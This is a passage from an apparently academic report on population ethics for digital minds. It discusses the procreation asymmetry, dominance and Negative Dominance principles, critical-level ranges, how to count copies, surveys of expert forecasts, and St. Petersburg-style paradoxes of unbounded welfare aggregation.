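Blocking the dominance argument doesn't settle what the developer may do. Thomas suggests extending the asymmetry to expected welfare. On this view, creating new people is wrong if each has negative expected welfare, and optional if each has positive expected welfare. In the batch case, each copy has an expected welfare of +2 if it is a welfare subject, so the developer may create the batch but doesn't have to. If the probabilities of good and bad lives were swapped, creating it would be wrong.

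Expected welfare is tricky to calculate for someone who might not exist. If we count nonexistence as zero, then not creating a person who would have a welfare of 10 counts as a loss of 10 for that person, which returns us to the total view. If we consider only a person's expected welfare given existence, a certain life at −10 ranks above a tiny chance of a life at −11, even though the second option would almost certainly avoid a bad life. A developer could make this second mistake by comparing designs only on how well the copies would fare if they were welfare subjects.

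Thomas's solution starts with two principles about when we must treat two choices alike. Personwise Supervenience applies when each person has the same probability of each combination of results across the options in both choices, so it doesn't matter how different people's results are correlated. Statewise Supervenience applies when, in each state, the same number of people face each combination in both choices, so it doesn't matter who gets which result within a state.

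We can use Personwise and Statewise Supervenience to remove the uncertainty from the batch case. Suppose we divide the 1,000 copies into ten groups of 100, and the probabilities into ten equally likely states. In the original gamble, all the groups have good lives in three states, have bad lives in two, and contain no welfare subjects in five. Now suppose we stagger the results so that each group still has three good states and two bad ones, but in every state exactly three groups have good lives and two have bad lives. Each copy's chances are unchanged, so Personwise Supervenience requires the same verdict. By Statewise Supervenience, it doesn't matter which copies do well in which state, so we can let the same 300 have good lives and the same 200 have bad lives in all ten states. The developer must then treat the original gamble exactly like a choice between creating nobody and creating,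 for certain, 300 lives at +10 and 200 lives at −10.

This equivalence can support either verdict. Thomas thinks that gambles like Eve's are clearly acceptable, and he tentatively infers that we may create a group containing some bad lives if its average welfare is positive. That would allow creating the 300 good and 200 bad lives, whose average is +2. But someone who is sure that it is wrong to create 200 miserable beings alongside 300 happy ones can use the same equivalence to reject the gamble. The batch case is a much harder test than Eve's, where the bad outcome is very unlikely and only slightly bad.

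Egalitarians can reject the equivalence. St. Jules explains in comments on *Teruji Thomas, 'The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term'*, a forum post by Pablo (2019), that those who care about equal outcomes may reject Personwise Supervenience, and those who care about fair chances may reject Statewise Supervenience. In the original batch, all the copies fare equally well in every state. Staggering their results introduces inequality, and fixing which 200 have bad lives takes away those copies' chance of a good one. Thomas sets these concerns aside to isolate the effect of the asymmetry.

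Thomas uses these principles to prove that we can reduce any choice either to one without uncertainty or to one that affects a single person. St. Jules compares the second reduction to a veil of ignorance, because it treats the choice as if one person might turn out to be anyone the choice affects. He doubts that trade-offs between different people should work like trade-offs within one person's prospects. His doubt applies to the mixture of 300 and 200, where the copies with bad lives don't benefit from the others' happiness.

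### Costs to existing people

Creating digital minds may also make existing people worse off. In one of Thomas's cases, Adam can live alone at welfare level 10, or at 9 with Eve and Cain, who are also at 9. Creating Eve and Cain is wrong on a "hard" version of the asymmetry, because their good lives can't justify any loss to Adam, but permissible on a "soft" version, because total welfare doesn't fall.

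Many theorists prefer the hard version, but Thomas finds it puzzling that new good lives could justify creating a bad life but not a small loss to Adam. The supervenience principles link Adam's case to a choice between giving Eve a one in three chance of existing at welfare level 10 and ensuring she exists at level 9. Either option seems permissible there, which also favors the soft version.

A further difficulty arises with three or more options. Suppose Adam could exist alone with welfare 100, Adam, Eve and Cain could all exist with welfare 105, or Adam could have 95 while Eve and Cain have 125. The second option seems better than the first for everyone who matters, and the third has higher total welfare than the second with the same people. But the third is worse for Adam than the first, and by the asymmetry the happiness of Eve and Cain doesn't require us to choose it. On the hard version,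 each option therefore loses to another. Thomas chooses among them by adapting the beatpath method from voting theory, which compares chains of pairwise victories by the size of the narrowest victory in each chain.

Stijn, a commenter on the forum post, argues that this method can have terrible results. Suppose the first option gives one person a welfare of 100. A second option raises that person to 400 and creates 1,000 others with neutral lives. A third gives the 1,000 others a welfare of 1 each but lowers the first person to −100. The second option beats the first by 300, and the third beats the second by 500. The first beats the third by 200, if we ignore the newcomers' good lives. But the third also beats the first indirectly, through the second, and the narrower victory in that chain is 300. This is larger than 200, so the method selects the third option. If the second option were unavailable,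 it would select the first. St. Jules agrees with the calculation and notes that the second option could be a realistic one, in which people create artificial minds to exploit them.

### Greedy neutrality

The dominance argument also has a version without uncertainty. The philosopher Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that the asymmetry favors human extinction, because some future people will be miserable and the happiness of the rest counts for nothing. Different people play the role that different states played before. Mogensen replies with a comparison of three populations (the names come from Southan's *Summary* of the paper):

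| | Poppy | Diego | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 5 | – | – |
| Population B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Population C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B adds two good lives to A, so by the asymmetry it is not worse than A. C is plausibly better than B, since Eva gains 4 and Diego loses only 2. If C were worse than A, B would be too, because B is worse than C. So C is not worse than A, even though it differs from A only by adding Diego's bad life and Eva's good life, which was supposed to be neutral.

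Broome called this kind of neutrality greedy because it can neutralize bad things. He found that implausible and rejected the view that creating good lives is neutral. Mogensen draws the opposite lesson, arguing that anyone who accepts the asymmetry already has good reason to deny Holtug's assumption that something bad and something neutral must add up to something bad.

The reasoning works for the batch case too. Suppose a duller program's copies would have lives at +1 in both the good and the bad state, and would not be welfare subjects in the middle one. Creating 1,000 of them can't produce a bad life, so it shouldn't be worse than creating none. If creating the original batch is better than creating the duller one, then it isn't worse than creating none either. The original batch is better by expected total welfare, at +1,000 compared with +500. But a developer who uses the concave function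 from earlier, which gives priority to the worse off, ranks the duller batch higher, so for her the asymmetry leaves open whether creating the original batch is worse than creating none.

Greed extends to harms to existing people. Poppy at welfare level 4 with a companion at 4 is better than Poppy at 5 with a companion at 1, which is not worse than Poppy alone at 5. The first outcome is therefore not worse than Poppy alone at 5, so adding the companion has neutralized Poppy's loss. Supporters of the hard version of the asymmetry would not accept this, so Mogensen's reply to Holtug fits the soft version much better.

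The philosopher David Benatar applies a similar asymmetry within a single life. He holds that the bad parts of a life make it worse for someone than never existing, while the good parts don't make it better, so coming into existence harms anyone who will suffer at all. Mogensen compares a life that has one period at welfare level 5 and another at −1 to a life that stays at 1 throughout. The first seems better, and Benatar accepts that the second is no worse than never existing, because it contains no suffering. If the first life is better than the second, it can't be worse than never existing, even though it includes some suffering.

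### Conscious AI and having children

Human parents also take a chance on their child's welfare, so an argument against creating digital minds may unintentionally count against having children too. In *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Chomanski (2021) examines three arguments against making AI that might be conscious and concludes that each, applied consistently, would make human procreation morally problematic at best.

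The dominance argument has the same consequence, because it forbids creation at any positive probability of a bad life. We know far more about how human lives go than about how digital ones would, and most people are glad to be alive, but that doesn't change the result. Anyone who cites this difference to oppose creating digital minds but not having children needs a rule that takes the probabilities into account. A rule based on expected welfare, for instance, could permit having a child but not running an untested program.

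Chomanski also argues that anti-natalists can consistently accept some kinds of conscious AI. Benatar holds that a life that contains no suffering is "neither a harm nor a benefit", so his objection to creating new lives would not apply to a program that could feel only pleasure, though it would be hard to know that a program was like that.

### A range of neutral levels

Incomparability doesn't prevent us from using expected values. We can use a range of critical levels, described earlier, and count an option as better only if it is better at every level. If the range starts at 0 and has no upper limit, adding a bad life is always worse, but adding a good life is never an improvement, because some levels in the range are higher than that life's welfare. Thomas notes that a view of this kind implies the asymmetry but never requires creating anyone, however much existing people would benefit.

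Lederman and colleagues raise a different problem for unlimited ranges, and it is serious for digital minds. Suppose each copy of a careful design has a 0.51 probability of being a welfare subject, with a good life at +10, and each copy of a crude design has a 0.50 probability, with a life at +1. At a critical level of c, the careful design's expected advantage per copy is 0.51 × (10 − c) − 0.50 × (1 − c), or 4.6 − 0.01c, which is negative once c exceeds 460. If c has no upper limit, the two designs are therefore incomparable, even though the careful one looks far better. Since nearly any change to a program could slightly alter its chance of being a welfare subject, a developer would often be unable to rank designs.

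An upper limit on the neutral range prevents this. With a range from 0 to 20, the careful design is better at every level in the range. The drawback is that good lives are neutral only up to 20, and above that there is a reason to create them. But the view avoids the repugnant conclusion and, unlike a view with a single positive critical level, never ranks a population of bad lives above a population of good ones.

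Creating the batch is neither better nor worse than creating none, as with the narrower range considered earlier. If we swapped the probabilities of good and bad lives, the batch would have negative value at every level, and creating it would be worse than creating none. These results match Thomas's version of the asymmetry if we treat incomparable options as permissible.

### Negative Dominance

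A range of neutral levels conflicts with another dominance principle, Negative Dominance, which Lederman introduced in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). Under this principle, one prospect can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is at least as good as some possible outcome of the second. If no outcome meets this condition, it is hard to see what could make the first prospect better.

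Suppose a developer can either create one mind at 10 for certain or flip a fair coin. Heads creates two minds at 11, and tails creates none. With a neutral range of 0 to 20:

| Critical level | Two minds at 11 | No mind | Coin flip (expected value) | One mind at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20 | −18 | 0 | −9 | −10 |

The expected value of the coin flip is 11 − c, and the value of one mind at 10 is 10 − c. The flip's expected value is higher by 1 at every critical level c, so the flip is the better prospect. But creating two minds at 11 is better than creating one at 10 only if c is below 12, and creating no mind is better than creating one at 10 only if c is above 10. The range includes levels below 10 and above 12, so both outcomes of the flip are incomparable with one mind at 10. By Negative Dominance, the flip can't be better.

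Giving up expected value doesn't remove the conflict. Tarsney and colleagues rely instead on a principle called Personal Good, which applies when each person has the same probability of existing under both options. If one option then gives someone a stochastically dominant prospect, and gives everyone else a prospect at least as good, it is better overall. Suppose the one mind at 10 will be X on heads and Y on tails:

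| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip: X | 11 | – |
| Coin flip: Y | 11 | – |
| One mind: X | 10 | – |
| One mind: Y | – | 10 |

X and Y each have an even chance of existing either way, but each would have a welfare of 11 instead of 10 under the coin flip. The flip is therefore better for both, and this follows without comparing existing with not existing.

The same conflict affects any view on which adding some good life always makes the outcome incomparable with the original, including the asymmetry once its defenders have used incomparability to escape the first dominance argument. The conflict doesn't depend on how wide the range is. If the range were only 9.9 to 10.1, we could lower the welfare of the coin flip's two minds from 11 to 10.01. Creating two minds at 10.01 is better than creating one at 10 if c is below 10.02, and creating none is better than creating one at 10 if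 c is above 10, so both outcomes are again incomparable with one mind at 10.

A theorem by Lederman and colleagues generalizes this. It uses the framework described earlier, which compares prospects on a set of measures of value. Adding Personal Good and some basic axioms rules out average and variable-value measures. If the ranking is also complete for any fixed population, the remaining measures can differ only in their critical levels. Adding Negative Dominance leaves only one critical level. It also makes the completeness assumption unnecessary, because the same kind of conflict arises if two outcomes with the same people are incomparable.

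### What defenders of incomparability can reject

A defender of neutral ranges can reject Personal Good. Some egalitarians already do, because it can favor an option that is certain to produce inequality. But X and Y are never unequal while both exist, so egalitarians have no special reason to reject it here. Tarsney and colleagues mention a more relevant doubt about whether a prospect can be good for someone at all, since people benefit from how their lives go and not from how they might have gone. They report that the philosopher Ralf Bader, who holds that populations of different sizes are always incomparable, would give up Personal Good.

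They think it is more natural to reject Negative Dominance, as Gustafsson's own version of the critical-range view already does. One reason is that the value of an outcome may be only a summary of how things go for individuals, so comparing outcomes by their value could miss that the coin flip improves the prospects of both X and Y.

Some philosophers compare options state by state and hold that an option can't be better if, in every state, its outcome is not at least as good as the alternative's. This principle is stronger than Negative Dominance, so anyone who rejects Negative Dominance must reject it too. Another of Thomas's cases may be a reason to reject the stronger principle anyway. One act creates Eve at 1 if a coin lands heads, and the other creates her at 10 if it lands tails. In each state the outcomes are incomparable, because only one of the acts creates Eve, so the stronger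 principle implies that the second act isn't better. But the second act stochastically dominates the first, because both give Eve an even chance of existing and the second gives her a much better life if she does. Thomas isn't sure what to say about this case. Ordinary Negative Dominance allows the second act to be better, since Eve at 10 is better than Eve at 1.

Negative Dominance and Personal Good also conflict without any incomparability if the number of possible people has no upper limit. Tarsney and colleagues describe two prospects. The first gives everyone better chances but is certain to produce negative total welfare, while the second is certain to produce positive total welfare. At least one of the principles must therefore have exceptions, which makes rejecting one of them in the finite case less of a drawback but doesn't settle which one to reject.

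Tarsney and colleagues suggest replacing Negative Dominance with a weaker condition. One prospect is better than another only if every acceptable way of completing the ranking places some outcome of the first above some outcome of the second, though the outcomes may differ between completions. The coin flip meets this condition. If the critical level is below 10, creating two minds at 11 is better than creating one at 10. If it is above 12, creating no mind is better than creating one at 10, and if it is between 10 and 12, both alternatives are better.

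This replacement appeals most to someone who thinks there is a correct critical level but that it is vague which level that is. A defender of the asymmetry might hesitate to accept this. If the critical level is vague, then it is also vague whether a developer who leaves a happy batch uncreated has chosen the worse outcome, whereas the original thought behind the asymmetry was that she clearly hasn't.

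## Copies, shared welfare and unknown numbers, 2020 to 2026

The batch case assumes that the developer creates exactly 1,000 minds, all with the same welfare. Copying could produce a very large number of minds, and it also changes the developer's risk.

### Cheap copies and strong claims

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", which gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Maximizing total welfare would then mean giving the monster everything. Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life, but he noted that a large enough population has the same effect. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have this effect through their numbers, their individual welfare, or both. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning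 resources into welfare.

The simplest way to get more welfare from given resources is to make more minds. Software can be copied quickly and exactly, and building more hardware is worthwhile as long as the minds running on it earn back its cost. The population could therefore grow exponentially until it reached some other limit, growing as much in a fraction of a lifetime as the human population does in centuries. Digital minds might also need little energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as many months of life.

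Each digital mind might also gain more welfare than a human does. Besides the faster and more intense experiences described earlier, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that reduce human pleasure. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, designers could create minds whose only desire is trivial to satisfy, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist. The last idea depends on one theory of welfare, whereas copying and cheap upkeep matter on almost any theory that gives digital minds moral status. The case that digital minds could be very numerous is therefore stronger than the case that each could have exceptional welfare.

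If a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources it needs as it gets larger, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the most total welfare. If welfare grows more quickly, a few giant minds do. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient at producing welfare. Someone maximizing average welfare would tend to favor giant minds in either case, because each has more welfare.

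The batch case leaves out the risk that such minds would have strong claims on what existing people own. Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans receive the rest. By total welfare, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it could still be at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds might make the world so much richer. The agreement would be hard to maintain once humans were a small minority.

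### One fate or a thousand

In the batch case, the copies all have the same welfare because the developer's doubts are about the program. If the correct theory of consciousness rules out conscious software, none of the 1,000 copies is conscious. Suppose instead that each copy's welfare were independent of the others', with the same probabilities as before.

The expected total would still be +1,000, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the expected value, would be about 221 instead of 7,000. The probability of a negative total would be about three in a million.

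It is hard to believe that identical programs could differ in whether they are conscious. It is easier to believe that they could differ in how well their lives go, since they might do different work for different users. The copies might therefore share an answer to the first question but not to the second. A developer could also run ten different designs with 100 copies each, with a separate fate for each design. All four cases have an expected total of +1,000:

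| What the copies share | Standard deviation of the total | Probability of a negative total | Probability of −5,000 or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fate for all 1,000 | 7,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One fate within each of ten groups | about 2,214 | about 0.25 | about 0.006 |
| Only whether they are welfare subjects | about 1,024 | under one in a billion | practically 0 |
| Nothing | about 221 | about three in a million | practically 0 |

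Using ten designs instead of one makes a severe loss much less likely but a negative total slightly more likely. With one design, the total has a 0.5 probability of being exactly zero. With ten, some of that probability moves to totals slightly above or below zero.

Adding more copies does not reduce the risk of a negative total if they all have the same welfare. With a million copies, the probability would still be 0.2, and the loss in that case would be 10 million. Even the ten designs are probably less independent than the table assumes, because one fact about consciousness could determine whether any of them has welfare.

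An expected sum of the kind described earlier is the same in all these cases, whatever its critical level and however much priority it gives to the worse off, because each copy contributes the same expected amount. Each copy also faces the same prospect in the first case as in the last, so someone who thinks the independent batch is better must say that it is better overall without being better for any copy. Stochastic dominance can't support that claim, because a dominant prospect has a higher expected total and these totals are equal. But creating the independent batch comes very close to dominating creating none, because the chance that its total is negative is only three in a million.

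Other rules treat the two batches differently. A risk-averse rule can reject the shared batch and accept the independent one. The expected-average rule also gives them different values. With 1,000 existing people at +4, creating the independent batch lowers the expected average to about 3.33, compared with 3.5 for the shared batch. The lower figure matches the pooled average because independence makes the number of welfare subjects almost certain to be near 500.

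A developer who mainly wants to avoid creating bad lives has a reason to prefer that the copies share the same fate, because there is then a 0.8 probability that none of them will have a bad life. If their fates are independent, about 200 copies will almost certainly have bad lives and about 300 will have good ones, which is close to the certain mixture that Thomas's principles treat as equivalent to the original gamble.

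A shared fate would also make testing much more useful. Suppose the developer could run one copy and find out how its life went. She would then run the other 999 only if the first had a good life, which would raise the expected total from 1,000 to 2,998. If the copies' fates were independent, she would learn nothing about the others from the test. Nobody has a test like this yet, so the developer faces the risk of a shared fate without this advantage.

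### What counts as one mind

The number of minds may be uncertain even when the developer knows exactly what is running. A single model can run as thousands of instances, each instance may hold several conversations, and the system may play a different character in each. Any of these might be the welfare subject. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, describes one model on one cluster of chips running the conversations of a hundred virtual friends. He would count a hundred minds because he counts them as users encounter them, whereas counting by hardware could give one.

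The choice can reverse what the average view implies. Suppose the developer knows that the batch will have good lives, with a total welfare of +10,000. Each of the 1,000 copies holds ten conversations, and its welfare is divided evenly among them. A thousand people already exist, each with a welfare of +4.

| Unit counted as a subject | Number of subjects | Welfare of each | Average if created | Change in value with a critical level of 2 |
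|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 10,000 | about 14.0 | +9,998 |
| Each running copy | 1,000 | 10 | 7.0 | +8,000 |
| Each conversation | 10,000 | 1 | about 1.3 | −10,000 |

Creating the batch raises average welfare from 4 to 7 if each copy is a subject, but lowers it to about 1.3 if each conversation is. The critical-level verdict also reverses, because that view subtracts 2 for each subject. The total view gives +10,000 in every row, because the computers and the total amount of welfare are the same however subjects are counted.

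The full batch case is just as sensitive to how minds are counted. Both averaging rules favored creation if existing people were below +2, but that threshold drops to +0.2 if each copy's welfare is divided among ten conversations that are separate subjects. An averager therefore has to decide how to count digital minds before deciding whether to create them, even if she already knows what experiences the software will have.

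Characters played by a digital mind also make subjects harder to count, because one mind may contain another. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that a digital actor could permissibly play someone in pain, as human actors do. But they warn that "method acting" might create a model of the character that suffers even though the actor doesn't. In that case, counting one subject per running program would leave out the character.

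### Exact duplicates

The table keeps total welfare fixed, which avoids the question of whether identical experiences add up. Bostrom and Shulman propose that, other things being equal, two independent runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, with the second run adding experience of exactly the same character as the first. On this view, a developer who runs a program on two machines at once to guard against hardware faults doubles the experience. Bostrom and Shulman offer their propositions as tentative starting points for discussion and don't argue for this one in detail.

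The amount of experience can double without the number of subjects doubling. Bostrom and Shulman list adding subjects and repeating an experience in one subject as separate ways to increase the quantity of experience. In their earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact or nearly exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. The answer doesn't matter on the total view if the experience counts twice either way, but it does on the average and critical-level views, because their verdicts depend on whether the second run adds a subject.

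If exact duplicates count only once, a thousand copies running in lockstep would add no more welfare than one copy, and on the total view the expected total of the batch would fall from +1,000 to +1. Creating the batch would still be better than creating none if it did not reduce the welfare of existing people. If it reduced their welfare by 500 units, creating the batch would be worthwhile only if duplicates counted separately.

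This doubt about whether to count copies separately applies only while they stay identical. Once they receive different inputs, their experiences diverge, and there is no longer a simple reason to count them as one. Identical copies must also have the same welfare, so the copies that carry the greatest risk in the earlier comparison are also the ones whose number is most in doubt.

### What experts expected in 2025

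Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who reported no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind more narrowly than this report usually does, as a computer system that is capable of subjective experience and has a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's.

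One question asked how long after the creation of the first digital mind the collective welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of various numbers of humans. Participants had to assume that the first one would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were:

| Humans matched in welfare capacity | Median years after the first digital mind |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 |
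| 1 million | 2 |
| 1 billion | 5 |
| 1 trillion | 10 |

Some participants expected much slower growth. Among those who did not answer "never", the mean estimate of the time to match a billion humans was about 89 years. The participants who best predicted their colleagues' answers tended to expect faster growth, but this pattern was not statistically significant after Caviola and Saad corrected for multiple comparisons.

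The assumption about 2040 probably shortened the forecasts. As one participant noted, if someone creates a digital mind by then, digital minds are presumably easy to create or a side effect of ordinary progress in AI, and more would follow quickly. Participants' median estimate of the probability that any digital mind would be created by 2040 was only 40 percent. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds especially likely or important. The five-year figure is therefore better evidence of what could happen if a digital mind is created by 2040 than of how soon a digital population equivalent to a billion humans will exist.

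Most participants expected digital welfare to come mainly from large numbers of minds rather than from individuals with extraordinary welfare capacity. Their median estimate was that, ten years after the first digital mind, minds with over 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity would account for 7.5 percent of digital welfare. The most common answer was zero. These estimates are compatible with Shulman and Bostrom, who mainly described what mature technology could achieve.

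A large capacity for welfare can also produce enormous suffering. Participants were asked whether digital minds' collective welfare would be positive or negative after ten years. The median answer was 5 on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 strongly positive, and about 20 percent expected negative welfare. These answers don't provide probabilities that could replace the 0.3 and 0.2 in the batch case, or show how closely one mind's welfare would depend on another's.

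Caviola and Saad did not specify how to count digital minds, partly because they could not find a suitable rule. They judged that most answers would not depend much on the choice of rule. This is reasonable for collective welfare capacity, which might stay the same however one divides it among subjects. But without a rule, the forecasts are less useful to someone who averages welfare across minds. As participants noted, the count could also affect whether a system meets the requirement of human-level capacity, because it might do so as a whole but not if each conversation were a separate mind.

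Participants also rated a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, setting aside whether anyone could enforce it. The median rating was 5 on a scale from 1 ("definitely bad") to 7 ("definitely good"), and 8 of the 65 who answered rated it as bad. The main argument in favor was that it would give researchers and institutions time to prepare. One argument against was that computing power would keep growing during the pause, so when it ended, developers could create a huge population at once instead of learning from a small one. Because the question excluded enforcement, the result shows some support for delay in principle but not for any workable policy.

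### An estimate of scale in 2026

Shiller, writing for the research organization Rethink Priorities in January 2026, estimated the number of digital minds without predicting which systems would be conscious. He used five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, interaction with an environment, learning, and flexible intelligence. A system can qualify without having all five. Using observable traits makes the count easier to predict, but it might include systems that aren't welfare subjects and omit some that are.

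His first method estimates demand. For each of a range of uses, including virtual friends, employees, robot pets and inhabitants of simulations, he estimates when a product could become viable, how many customers it might attract, and how quickly they would adopt it. Adding up the results across uses gives the following totals:

| Year | Median | Mean | Upper estimate (97.5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
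| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12.1 billion | 91 billion |

The median column adds the medians for each use, which generally does not give the median of the total. The upper estimates assume that every use reaches its high figure at once. The columns therefore give only a rough size for the whole population, not a probability forecast.

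The second method estimates supply. Shiller projects the world's AI computing power, guesses what share will run digital minds, and divides by the power each mind needs. In his moderate scenario for 2050, 0.1 percent of this power could run about 32 million minds at once if each needs as much computation as a human brain, or about 23 billion if each needs only as much as the small language model Llama-2 7B. Shiller considers shares from 0.001 to 10 percent and acknowledges that these limits have no firm basis. The calculation still supports his conclusion that computing power is unlikely to be the main constraint, since most minds would not need to run all the time.

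Counting individuals can also hide large differences in how much they run. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for 6 hours a week and that an inhabitant of a simulation is always active, so 28 virtual friends would run for as many hours as one inhabitant. When he weights the minds by running time and by how strongly they display the five traits, virtual friends and robot pets become the largest groups at the median.

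Someone maximizing expected total welfare should care more about the mean than the median. Shiller's mean for 2050 is about nine times the median, mainly because of unlikely scenarios with vast numbers of digital employees, researchers or simulated inhabitants. Demand for digital friends depends on the number of humans, while demand for research might have no clear limit. Shiller's figures are all finite, but numbers without an upper bound would create further conflicts between dominance principles.

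### When numbers and welfare are related

Multiplying one of these population estimates by the expected welfare of a typical mind gives the expected total welfare only if population size and welfare are unrelated, and they may well be related. Shulman and Bostrom describe a future in which competition drives digital minds' wages down to the cost of their hardware, and owners frequently delete older minds to make room for more productive ones. If poverty and short lives make these minds worse off, the largest populations may also be the unhappiest. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants suggested the opposite, because happier minds might be more productive or easier to sell, which would give developers a reason to make more of them.

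Either relationship could change the decision. Suppose the developer in the batch case expects demand to lead to 1,000 copies if their lives are good but 2,000 if they are bad. With the same probabilities as before, the expected total is 0.3 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 20,000, or −1,000, so creating the copies is worse than creating none. If the developer instead expects 2,000 copies if their lives are good and 1,000 if they are bad, the expected total is +4,000. The expected number of welfare subjects rises only from 700 to 800, so most of the change comes from whether the larger population has the good lives or the bad ones.

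## Proofs that dominance conflicts with impartial aggregation, 2020 to 2024

Suppose a developer tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and then creates minds with a welfare of +1 each. She creates two minds if she tosses once, four if she tosses twice, and the number doubles with every further toss.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
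| Minds created | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Contribution to expected total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

The expected total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which exceeds every finite number, although every possible result is a finite number of minds. This is a version of the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a game whose cash prizes double in the same way. Every mind created is sure to have a mildly good life, so the developer is uncertain only about how many there will be.

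### Trading any result for a fresh play

For a developer who ranks prospects by expected total, no outcome, finite or infinite, is exactly as good as this game. If she capped the game at n tosses and created nobody when none of them landed heads, the expected total would be n. The full game is never worse than the capped one and sometimes better, so by statewise dominance it is better than n mildly happy minds for certain, whatever n is. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows that no infinite outcome is exactly as good as the game either. If some outcome were better than any finite number of mildly happy minds, having it for certain would dominate playing the game, because the game always ends with a finite number.

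This leads to bad trades. Suppose the first heads comes on the fourth toss, so the developer is about to create 16 minds. Someone offers to cancel that result and let her play again, but existing people would lose 100 units of welfare. A fresh play is worth more than 116 units to her, so she accepts. She would also have accepted after any other result, however large. Her plan therefore amounts to playing once and losing 100 units, and keeping the first result stochastically dominates it. If she foresees this, she will even give up 50 units to avoid learning the first result, although she could have learned it and kept it without losing any welfare.

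Russell and Isaacs, who use a similar example about lottery tickets, trace the problem to what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, one option is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good given each possible answer to some question, even a question with infinitely many answers. If it is also better given some answer, it is better overall. Suppose there are two independent plays, A and B. Given any particular result of A, playing B is better, because B is worth more than any finite number of minds. By the same reasoning, playing A is better given any particular result of B. The principle therefore implies that each play is better than the other, which is impossible.

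The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the original principle, which covers questions with finitely many answers. Ranking by expected total satisfies it. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the finite principle support the infinite one equally well. These reasons are that following your preferences shouldn't lead you to a dominated plan, that you shouldn't have to pay to avoid information, and that you should take the advice of a friend who shares your values and knows more than you do. Anyone who accepts expected value for these reasons has the same reasons to reject an unbounded total.

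Russell and Isaacs have doubts about this conclusion. They discuss an imaginary Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any nonzero chance of a long life, provided the life is long enough. His preferences seem sane, but they generate a St. Petersburg game. Similar preferences about saving large numbers of people seem at least as reasonable.

### A prospect better than itself

The problem doesn't depend on giving outcomes numerical values. It needs only an endless list of outcomes in which an even chance of the next one, and otherwise of creating nobody, is always better than having the current one for certain. On the total view, creating 3, 9, 27 and so on minds at +1 forms such a list. Consider this prospect:

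| Minds created | 0 | 3 | 9 | 27 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

Suppose we replace each result with a 1/2 chance of the next larger result and a 1/2 chance of nobody. Every replacement is an improvement. The new prospect has a 1/4 chance of three minds (half of the original 1/2 chance of nobody), a 1/8 chance of nine minds, and so on, with the remaining 1/2 on nobody. These are the same probabilities as in the original prospect. If improving every part of a prospect improves the whole, this prospect is better than itself.

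Someone might answer that improving infinitely many parts at once need not improve the whole. A much weaker principle fails when lives can also be bad:

| Result | 1 life at +1 | 3 lives at −1 | 9 lives at +1 | 27 lives at −1 | 81 lives at +1 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |
| Contribution to expected total | +0.5 | −0.75 | +1.13 | −1.69 | +2.53 | … |

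If we group the results in pairs from the left, every pair contributes a negative amount, so the prospect is a lottery over gambles that are each worse than creating nobody. If we leave the first result on its own and pair the rest, every group contributes a positive amount, so the same prospect is also a lottery over gambles that are each better than creating nobody. A developer who ranks gambles by expected total can avoid a contradiction only by saying that a lottery over improvements might not be an improvement, which is much harder to accept than denying that St. Petersburg games have a fair price.

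### Each mind's own prospect

With finitely many possible outcomes, concern for individuals' prospects is compatible with dominance, and Gustafsson and colleagues could derive addition from the two together. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, proves that the two conflict when the possible number of individuals has no upper bound. His principle about individuals is Anteriority, which he takes from McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas. It says that two prospects are equally good if each possible person has the same chance of existing under both and, given existence, the same chances of each level of welfare. People who refuse to compare a life with nonexistence can still accept Anteriority, because it doesn't require that comparison.

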